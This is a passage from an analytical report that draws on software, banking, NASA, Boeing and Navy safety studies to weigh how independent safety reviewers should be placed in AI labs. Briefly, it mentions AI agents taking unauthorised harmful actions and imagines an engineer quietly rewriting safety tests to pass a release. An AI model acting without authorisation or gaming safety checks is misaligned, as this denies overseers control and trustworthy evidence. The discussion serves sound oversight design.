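| That manager's staff as a share of the department | 7 of 30 | Larger |
| Share of edits from the main department | 200 of 250 | Smaller |
| Share of the binary's engineers who work under that manager | 5 of 32 | Smaller |
| Departments that made more than a tenth of the edits | 2 | More |

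Most of these measures indicate whether one close group looked after the binary or many distant groups changed it. Thirty-two engineers form 496 possible pairs, and any pair could misunderstand each other. If they all work for one manager near the bottom of the organisation chart, that manager probably knows the code and can settle a disagreement about it, whereas a senior executive who is their only common manager has the authority to settle it but may never have read the code.

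The researchers combined the measures using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum *z* of the measures into a probability of e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*). If the probability was above one half, they classed the binary as failure-prone. They split the binaries at random 50 times, each time fitting the weights on two-thirds of them and testing on the other third. They also built models from five kinds of more traditional information.

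| Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| How much the code had changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between parts of the code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| How much of the code the tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The organisational model did better on both than any model based on the code. A manager who used it to choose what to test further would have wasted fewer tests and missed fewer failure-prone binaries.

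The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the organisation chart contributed. One of the eight organisational measures, the number of edits, is also in the model of code changes, and another, the number of engineers who edited a file, can be counted without a chart. All eight measures improved the prediction, so the chart added something, but the results don't show how much of the advantage came from it.

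A good prediction also doesn't show that the organisation caused the failures. Difficult code may fail often and need help from many departments. If managers sent more engineers to binaries that were already in trouble, the higher count would have been a result of the trouble. Microsoft could have learned more about the cause by giving some widely shared binaries a single owner and leaving similar ones unchanged.

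The cause doesn't matter for deciding what to test. An AI lab could calculate the same measures for the code that trains and monitors its models, and inspect the files with no clear owner first. Nagappan and colleagues concluded that a team of about 30 engineers with three levels of management is large enough for the method. The method would work less well on the model itself, because training produces all the weights together and no team writes a particular part of them. A dangerous ability also differs from a crash, because a model that has such an ability can still work perfectly for every customer.

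Vista also shows how quickly a company can lose its knowledge of old code. On average, 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows, and only two of them had released changes to the same binary in Windows Server 2003.

### Does software copy the organisation that wrote it?

The Vista study built on Melvin Conway's 1968 observation that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. If three teams build a program, it will probably have three main parts, and those parts will connect well only where the teams talk to each other. As *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) explains, a more general version became known as the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that loosely connected organisations will make products whose parts are more separate.

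*Organisational Structure Patterns in Agile Teams* (2020) describes a test of this hypothesis on open-source software. Researchers separately mapped which developers communicated and changed code together, and which parts of the software depended on each other. The two maps matched, as the hypothesis predicts.

A match between the structure of an organisation and the structure of its software doesn't show which came first. Conway thought the organisation shapes the software, but sensible managers also create teams to fit the software they already have. In open-source projects, developers can choose what to work on, and two people who work on connected parts will naturally end up talking.

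To study whether a match improves quality, researchers measure socio-technical congruence, the share of necessary coordination that people actually carry out. If 40 pairs of engineers write code that depends on each other's and 30 of those pairs talk, congruence is 75%. *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (2012) cites a study by Gokpinar and colleagues in which a worse match between a product's parts and people's communication was associated with more incident reports. But the paper also concludes from the wider literature that the effect of congruence depends on the setting.

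Physical distance may matter less than these organisational gaps. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) discusses a study of software that one company developed at several sites, and suggests that organisation matters much more for quality than geography. If so, moving safety reviewers to the same floor as the engineers would help less than giving them shared tools, common schedules and a clear owner for each piece of code.

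### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks employ many people whose job is to restrain their colleagues, a role that studies of papers and software don't cover. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested them all at about the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the assets of the US banking system.

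They built a risk management index for each bank and year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer of the bank;
- whether that person was among its five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
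- whether that committee met more often than average.

The researchers set the weights with principal component analysis, which gives more weight to facts that tend to occur together, so they didn't have to decide which facts mattered most.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% less tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 5.4% reduction in tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times, the reduction was 13.2%, equivalent to an average loss of about 4.1% instead of 4.7% on the worst days.

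Banks with strong risk officers didn't seem to give up much profit for this protection. They earned more on their assets than other banks in ordinary years too, although their shares did no better in those years. This is some evidence against the worry that powerful reviewers stop too much good business.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

The result could have arisen even if no risk officer prevented a loss. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks and 50 bold ones. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 30% of the bold ones fail, whether or not they have a strong risk officer. Forty of the cautious banks have hired one, but only ten of the bold banks have. On average, seven of the 50 banks with strong officers will fail, compared with 13 of the other 50, so the officers appear to cut failures almost in half despite having no effect.

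Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks learn from bad experiences by looking at those that lost most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. In the following years, these banks had lower scores for risk control than other banks, and their scores rose no faster. This suggests that a bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both the risks it takes and the officers it hires.

Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for its attitude to risk only if that attitude stays the same. A new chief executive might sell the riskiest loans and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have reduced the bank's risk.

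To deal with changes like this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrument, meaning something that affects a bank's later losses only through its controls. For each bank, the instrument was the average rise in the index at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. Many banks strengthened their controls in those years, possibly because of the Russian crisis and a new US banking law. A rise at other banks can't reflect a change in one bank's own attitude to risk. Using only the part of each bank's score that the instrument predicted, they still found that stronger controls went with lower tail risk.

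The instrument makes it less likely that changing attitudes fully explain the result. But banks of similar size often do similar business under similar supervision, so a rise in other banks' scores could accompany lower losses for reasons unrelated to risk officers. The instrument also predicted a bank's score only moderately well. In the analysis of 2001–2010, the usual statistic for its strength was 9.2, slightly below the common rule of thumb of ten.

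A further test allowed for the possibility that a bank's past losses affect both its controls and its current risk, and gave a similar result. The check on that test's assumptions returned a p-value of exactly 1, which statisticians often treat as a warning that the model has too many instruments for the check to detect a problem.

Some of the findings also weakened between drafts. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with high scores had held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and had traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, the difference in derivatives trading was not significant, and the difference in mortgage securities was no longer significant once they allowed for the largest banks holding disproportionately more of them. The mortgage result matters because avoiding those securities was the most obvious way for a risk officer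 to have protected a bank.

### Which part of the index matters?

A lab copying the safer banks would need to know whether to raise its risk officer's rank or improve its board. To separate the two, Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the board's oversight. But when they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly related to tail risk.

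The index also leaves out most of the five tests of independence. It measures the risk officer's importance and the board's attentiveness, but not what the officer is allowed to see, whether she can stop a trade or who can dismiss her. An officer may be well paid because she has real influence or because the bank wants her to keep quiet.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether banks' performance was related to who their risk officer reported to. The study used 2006 governance data on 372 US banks and the banks' share prices and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

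This is the closest match to Petra's situation in any of these studies, and it supports giving a reviewer like her direct access to the board. But the comparison may rest on few banks, since only 49 of the 372 had a risk officer on the executive board. It also has the same problem in establishing cause. A board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer probably worries about risk already, and it might have restrained the chief executive whoever the risk officer reported to.

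Most of Aebi and colleagues' other measures of risk governance, including whether the risk officer was on the executive board and whether the bank had a separate risk committee, had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis. This fits poorly with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which scores a bank higher if its risk officer is an executive. However, Aebi and colleagues included many more banks, and rank may matter more in a huge company where a junior officer would never meet the people taking the risks.

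### Independent from whom?

Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, were poor predictors of how banks performed in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better than others, and did worse on some measures. They cite a study by Erkens and colleagues of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, in which firms with more independent boards had worse share returns. Cornett and colleagues found the opposite in about 300 US banks, so the question isn't settled.

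Aebi and colleagues think that boards pushed their banks to make money for shareholders, which before the crisis meant taking more risk. A director who is completely independent of the chief executive can still want the bank to grow faster than the chief executive does. Similarly, reporting to an AI lab's board protects a safety reviewer from the chief executive, but it helps her less if the board mostly represents investors who also want an early launch.

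The choice of period also favours the cautious banks. Aebi and colleagues point out that a strict risk officer in a boom may reduce returns and disappoint investors, who see competitors earning more. A study that starts with the crisis measures the losses an officer prevented but not the profits she turned away. In the terms used for AI releases, it leaves out false stops and counts only false approvals. Ellul and Yerramilli's longer period is better in this respect.

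Both bank studies also measured harm to the bank itself, through its share price, profits or loans. A bank loses money on bad loans, so its owners have some reason to listen to a risk officer. If an AI model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no part of the lab. The studies' results may therefore overstate how much an internal officer would achieve at a lab, where more of the officer's objections would concern harm to outsiders.

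### Too few labs for statistics

There are too few AI labs to repeat the bank studies on them. Among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues rated, a correlation between reviewers' independence and safety would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Greer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and team performance. Researchers would need about 1,200 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

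Counting models or incidents instead of companies would help researchers less than the larger sample suggests. Twenty models from one lab share the same executives, board and rules, so they provide little more evidence about those rules than one model would. Labs also write their own incident reports, so a high count may only mean that a lab's reviewers are honest, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

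## Accident inquiries in spaceflight, aviation and submarines

An accident inquiry examines one organisation in much more detail than a statistical study, which compares many organisations on a few measures. Investigators read e-mails and meeting notes and question the people who wrote them, so they can often establish who knew of a danger, whom they told and who could have stopped the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) draws on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews, and gives as much attention to NASA's organisation as to the damaged spacecraft.

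### Three requests for a photograph

NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punched through the heat-resistant front edge of the left wing. Nobody knew about the hole. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got into the wing and melted its aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

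Engineers reviewing film of the launch saw the strike on the second day, 17 January. None of their cameras showed the damage clearly, so Bob Page, who chaired the group, asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the US military could take. The engineers assigned to assess the damage made two more requests on 21 January. One went informally through a manager at a contractor. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, e-mailed the other to his superiors in the engineering department. He warned that without better pictures the team's answers could range from acceptable to "horrible".

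Two shuttle managers acted on the informal requests. Lambert Austin phoned the military on 21 January, but only to ask what getting pictures would involve. The next morning Wayne Hale asked the military to start planning. Neither had authorisation from Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight. Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and all said no. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said publicly that she hadn't known the assessment team wanted pictures, but the board found that she never asked the team.

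The engineers took the cancellation as a final refusal. They had to prove that the strike was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought NASA managers should instead have demanded evidence that Columbia was safe. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 puts the burden of proof where the board wanted it, because staff are supposed to pause a run unless they can rule out a breach.

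Layers of management made things worse because, as the board describes, reports get shorter and simpler as they move up a hierarchy. The team's 40-minute briefing had become a three-minute item by the time it reached Ham's meeting. But informal contacts outside the hierarchy also misled the managers. A trusted expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who was easy to reach, told them early on and without any analysis that foam was only a maintenance problem. A flatter NASA would have made such conversations easier, but that helps only if managers also talk to people who disagree with them.

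Safety staff attended the meetings but raised no objections. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about a possible request for military pictures and left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

Pictures might have saved the crew. NASA later calculated that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that cleaned their air. The board considered a rescue conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, which was the day Ham cancelled Page's request. The five days that passed before anyone acted on the request may therefore have mattered more than the cancellation.

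### One programme in charge of schedule, budget and safety

The Shuttle Program controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Its managers could therefore relax a requirement to relieve schedule pressure. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, quoted in Warwick's news report on its findings.

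The safety staff depended on the same programme, which bought their services and so decided how much checking to pay for. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at once, and was supposed to independently assess his own activities. He would fail the tests of independence on reporting line and budget. The board adds that safety staff who wanted to object usually faced people with more information and more analysts.

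The board recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would:

- set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them;
- analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and run the systems for reporting them;
- decide which events count as anomalies;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters' safety office would also take direct charge of the programme's safety staff and get its own funding.

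The third task could have changed what happened to Columbia. Foam had hit another shuttle's booster in October 2002. Managers gave this foam loss a lower status than "anomaly", the classification they had used for earlier losses from the same part of the tank, and nobody discussed it at the review before Columbia's launch. At an AI lab, whoever decides whether an odd test result is an "incident" has similar control over what later reviewers see.

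When an authority owns the requirements, they stand unless the programme manager asks it for an exception. A reviewer with a veto, by contrast, has to notice a problem and object to it, usually late in the project. In a question-and-answer session published by the Department of Energy, a speaker explained that having to get a waiver from outside the programme creates a "balance of power".

### How NASA carried out the recommendation, then changed it

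NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts called warrant holders. Each was responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for an engineering discipline. They didn't report to programme managers, and their funding came from a general pool at headquarters. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters.

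Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved this authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Three groups now had to certify a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office certified that the programme manager had complied.

Engineers in these departments worked on the shuttle every day, so they knew it well but were less detached from the project than a separate authority would have been. They still had their own chain of command. In *The Role of Governance*, an article he wrote while administrator, Griffin (2013) explains that the technical and programme chains met only at the top of NASA. He thought that if one chain controlled the other, either cost and schedule or technical perfection would always take priority.

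The new arrangement was soon tested, when engineers worried about 37 small foam ramps on the shuttle Discovery's fuel tank before its July 2006 flight. Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006) reported that O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both refused to endorse the launch on the official certificate. Griffin overruled them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it unprecedented for NASA to launch after its safety office and chief engineer had found the risk unacceptable.

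In a statement released by NASA (2006), the two men said that the ramps should be redesigned before the flight but that they expected the crew to return safely. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue flight. O'Connor considered the risk of losing the shuttle unacceptable, but not the risk of losing the crew.

In 2003, O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers over the pictures of Columbia. In 2006, he put his objection in writing and explained it to reporters. The separate chain of command may have made that easier, but so might the deaths of seven astronauts, and one official's change of behaviour isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes.

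Griffin thought the process had worked well because a decision of that size deserved the attention of NASA's top management. Harold Gehman, who had chaired the Columbia board, had warned against relying on top management. At a congressional hearing described in SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, he predicted that cost and schedule pressures would return within 18 months or so, and he wanted a process that could settle such disputes without managers stepping in. Under Griffin's system an objection was certain to reach the top, but whoever was in charge could still overrule it. Discovery's safe landing is little evidence of who was right, since even a shuttle with a one in 50 chance of being lost would return safely 49 times out of 50.

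### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees, called authorised representatives, checked designs against the FAA's rules while Boeing paid their salaries. The arrangement helps because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better. But a representative who found a problem might have to delay her employer's most important product.

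In 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. Thirty-nine per cent of those who answered perceived it, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash, although the survey measured perceptions and can't show how many technical decisions the pressure changed.

The US House transportation committee, which published the survey figures in its September 2020 report, also traced who had known about the software. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail whether relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable. The committee found that some authorised representatives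 had failed to pass important information to the FAA, and that others had raised concerns inside Boeing but had not told the FAA or got the design changed.

The FAA was a separate organisation with full authority to stop the aircraft by refusing to certify it, but it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew and didn't have the information it needed. FAA officials also told the committee that their managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

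*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that Boeing cited the software's successful use in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it relied on an old model's safety tests for a new model with more tools or more freedom to act.

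Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA must now approve each of these employees and assign them advisers. Managers who interfere with the employees' work can face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs.

The law also required a review by an expert panel, which reported to the FAA in February 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of these employees, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom it lays off first. Petra, the invented safety reviewer, faces a similar risk because the head of research sets her bonus.

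### Three authorities for every submarine

The US Navy lost the nuclear submarine Thresher, with 129 people aboard, during a deep dive in April 1963. Two months later it started SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if some gets in. The Columbia board presented SUBSAFE as a model for NASA.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three authorities. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority decides which designs and materials are acceptable. A safety and quality authority checks that the shipyard followed the requirements. The programme manager may choose among acceptable options but can't relax a requirement without approval from both other authorities. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, exceptions have to pass a hierarchy of two reviewers, so the Navy accepts some unnecessary delays in return for fewer dangerous exceptions.

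Before the Navy certifies a submarine, it audits the evidence that the submarine meets the requirements. It also audits whether shipyards and offices are following the programme's procedures. After the loss of Thresher, the Navy restricted how existing submarines could operate, including how deep they could dive, until each had been independently certified. A submarine that failed could therefore still do some useful work, which made it easier for a reviewer to refuse certification.

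The board also noted that SUBSAFE grants few waivers, teaches staff about past losses and is relatively well protected from budget pressure. NASA, by contrast, had cut its shuttle budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick.

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Kroll and colleagues write that SUBSAFE covered Scorpion, but that the Navy had shortened the submarine's overhaul by leaving out safety-critical work. The Navy doesn't count the loss as a failure of the programme because it had never certified the submarine. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so Scorpion is weaker evidence about whether certification works than about whether the Navy could put off the programme's work when it urgently wanted a ship at sea.

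The improvement since 1963 is impressive, but not all of it is due to SUBSAFE, because submarine designs, materials and navigation also got better over those decades. The Navy also introduced the parts of the programme together, as happened with the pollution reforms in Gujarat, so we can't tell from the Navy's record how much separating the three authorities contributed.

### Why the submarine record doesn't transfer to AI

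Engineers know which failures SUBSAFE has to prevent. Water pressure rises predictably with depth, and an inspector can test a weld or a valve against a written standard. A lab can't yet write a comparable list of the parts a language model's safety depends on, because nobody designed the model's weights one by one. An AI technical authority could control the requirements, as the Navy's does, and still be unsure whether a model that met them all was safe.

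Submarines also change slowly. The Navy operates a submarine for decades and can apply what it learns from one to others of the same design. AI labs release new models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so lessons go out of date faster and reviewers have less time to learn them. The Navy also doesn't have to launch a submarine before a commercial competitor does.

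A long record also allows much stronger conclusions than a short one. The Columbia board cites Naval Reactors, a separate Navy programme that manages nuclear propulsion and had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents were independent and equally likely each year, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about one in 1,800 per reactor. At the same confidence level, an AI lab that had released 20 models without a disaster could rule out only a risk above about 14% per release, and only if the next model were no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

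An AI lab could copy the Navy's division of responsibility more easily than its safety record. One team could set the requirements for a release, another could check the evidence, and a third could manage the launch without the power to grant itself exceptions. The lab could also limit what a model may do until the evidence is complete, much as the Navy limited how deep uncertified submarines could dive. It could easily adopt a practice from Naval Reactors, where managers must make the critical examination themselves if nobody offers a dissenting view.

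### What inquiries leave out

Accident investigators read thousands of messages looking for warnings, and because they know the outcome, the warnings that came true stand out. The Columbia board tried to correct for this by reconstructing how foam loss had looked to NASA at the time. About 10% of the flights with usable pictures had lost foam from the same part of the tank, and the earlier shuttles had landed safely. Each safe landing seemed to show the foam was harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, called this gradual acceptance of a fault the "normalization of deviance".

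Hindsight also makes the downsides of stopping a launch look smaller than they were. Suppose engineers object to 20 of an agency's 100 launches, and each of those 20 has a 5% chance of disaster while the others are perfectly safe. If managers ignore every objection, the agency should expect one disaster. Investigators will correctly find that managers ignored a clear warning, and may recommend that such objections always stop a launch. That rule would also have stopped the 19 launches that ended safely. This may be worthwhile for a crewed spacecraft, but investigators can't establish that by studying only the launch that failed.

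The right comparison would include similar organisations, or the same organisation when nothing went wrong. The board mentions that NASA postponed launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts. So the same programme, with the same managers in charge of schedule and safety, did stop work when a danger looked obvious, and its structure can't fully explain the Columbia accident. Structure may matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was with foam and often is with AI models.

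The board also looked at successful organisations, but it chose them because they were successful. Its closest thing to a controlled comparison involves the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The failure rate was 2.9% for the rockets it checked and 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credits the independent checks with significantly reducing engineering errors. But the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets or spent more on each one, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

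Inquiries into near misses can reduce the bias a little. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the space station on a crewed test flight. Nobody was hurt, but NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) carries a NASA statement placing the flight in the most serious class of mishap, partly because of what could have happened. Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership. People may judge such decisions a little more fairly when nobody has died, but NASA still looked into this flight because something had gone wrong.

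An accident inquiry provides good evidence that a message never reached a particular manager, because investigators can check the message and ask the manager. It provides weaker evidence that a different organisational structure would have prevented the accident, and even weaker evidence of how many harmless projects that structure would delay. Heimann's model of NASA includes both kinds of mistake, failing to prevent accidents and delaying harmless projects, but it doesn't provide data on how often each occurs.

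### Safety culture is not something to install

Kroll and colleagues find six recurring problems across many disasters and call them "unlearned lessons". Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, rush constantly and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and they leave front-line workers to take the blame. In one example, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later after losses from rising rates.

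The paper has the same weakness as the inquiries it relies on. It illustrates each problem with disasters but says the same conditions are widespread in the technology industry. If most technology companies rush and most avoid catastrophe, rushing alone isn't enough to identify which company is about to have one. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself and attribute the danger to the wider system of people, incentives and machines. This view is a useful corrective for a lab that treats a good test score as proof of safety, but it helps less with models that take harmful actions nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents did in the month the paper appeared.

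After an accident, organisations often promise to build a "safety culture", as if they could create one on demand. Kroll and colleagues warn against this remedy, arguing that culture grows out of an organisation's history, power relations and daily habits. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but whether the objection changes anything depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards.

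Appointing an official critic can fail for the same reason. The paper cites experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent wasn't genuine. At a lab, a critic with no access to information, no protection from retaliation and no influence over the decision could even do harm by making a weak review look thorough.

Kroll and colleagues think it helps if an organisation agrees in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument again before every launch. Their example is the "error budget" that engineers use to keep large websites running. If a team promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often override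 the rule, but they have to explain why in a written review afterwards.

An AI lab could set similar limits, such as delaying a release if testing finds more than a set number of serious unauthorised actions. But a limit on a website's downtime protects the owner's own business, because the owner loses customers when the site goes down. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the pressure to keep to such a limit will have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

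## What people inside AI labs report about structure and collaboration

Unless an accident leads to an inquiry, outsiders mostly learn how an AI lab works day to day from staff who choose to talk. They have seen the lab from the inside, but they often have a reason to praise or attack it, and each has seen only part of it.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen (2025) described the company in detail three weeks after leaving it. He was on its technical staff from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Thubron, in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. He had previously founded a company, and at OpenAI he helped launch Codex, an agent that writes software. He left on good terms and wrote that he might go back, so he had reason to describe OpenAI favourably, but he also described several problems.

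When French-Owen joined OpenAI, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned there wasn't one, although the company later started making quarterly plans. A few people would begin a project without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI decided to launch one.

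This way of working was fast. About 17 people, including eight engineers and four researchers, built Codex in seven weeks. When they needed experienced engineers from the ChatGPT team, they asked its managers and had two the next day. Staff were free to start projects, but senior executives followed the work closely and joined in discussions.

The drawback was duplicated work, such as the half a dozen or so libraries (reusable pieces of code) that French-Owen saw for jobs like managing queues. OpenAI had no central committee to decide how its software should fit together, and the team that planned to do the work usually decided. Several prototypes of a new product can be useful because people can compare them and pick the best, but duplicate libraries are harder to justify because an engineer who fixes a flaw in one may leave it in the others.

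Letting the team that does the work decide settles technical disagreements quickly, and that team usually knows the most. This works badly for disagreements about safety, because a development team would be judging the risk of its own model. French-Owen doesn't describe what happened when a product team and a safety reviewer disagreed. He writes that more people worked on safety than readers of OpenAI's critics might guess, and that they focused more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than on theoretical ones such as models that seek power.

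He also noticed that researchers tended to avoid problems they considered boring or already solved. Repeating last month's safety tests on a slightly different model is both, so a lab where researchers choose their own work may have to assign someone to do it.

### Fifty engineers per manager at Meta

In March 2026, Meta set up an applied AI engineering division to supply data and tools for improving its models. The division could have up to 50 employees per manager, according to a leaked memo cited in The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI 'Data Engine' Teams to Train Smarter Models* attributed the same ratio to employees who knew of the plan, and linked it to Mark Zuckerberg's remarks to investors about flattening teams.

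*Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) describes a ratio that would leave a manager at most 48 minutes of a forty-hour week for each engineer. André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour in London, told Zillman, "It's going to end in tragedy." Spicer thinks flat structures suit software engineers better than most people, because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional norms. But he expects managers to burn out, junior staff to be overlooked and the loudest people to take up most of the managers' time. He thinks the right number of people per manager is about seven, and said large teams usually sort themselves into smaller groups with unofficial leaders.

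Spicer was predicting from outside, before the division had done much, but reports from later in the year partly support him. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) drew on engineers the author knew at the company and accused its leaders of wrecking a culture that had trusted engineers to do good work. In September, *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026) summarised a Reuters investigation which found that morale was low and that Meta's leaders had decided to cut team sizes by 60% before Zuckerberg changed his mind. The same month, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported that Meta had spent a year telling managers to write code and was now asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

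Meta's leaders therefore seem to have decided that they had too few managers. Meta's case is weak evidence about flat teams in general, because a plan to cut teams by 60% would damage morale under any structure, and unhappy engineers may be more willing to talk to journalists. None of these reports measured how the structure affected the safety of Meta's models.

The memo also put training tasks, data collection and evaluations in one team. That makes it easy for the people who write training tasks to learn from test results. But people who write both the tasks and the tests may overlook the same dangers in each.

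### Same-day changes at xAI

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, described an even more informal workplace on a podcast in January 2026. "No one tells me 'no,'" he said, as quoted in *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights*. He said he could usually carry out a good idea the same day and that the boundaries between teams were fuzzy.

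Ghori was still an employee when he said this, which gave him a reason to be positive, and he had been there for less than a year. He left within days. IBTimes UK attributed his departure to the interview in its headline, *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, but Ghori said only that he had left and had "nothing but love" for his former team.

Whether this much freedom is dangerous depends on what an engineer can change alone. Rewording an error message doesn't need review, but an engineer who could rewrite a safety test and put it into use the same afternoon could change the outcome of a release without anyone noticing. A lab could let engineers make most changes alone and require a second person to approve the few that affect safety tests, monitoring or access to the model's weights.

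### Engineers and researchers with the same job title

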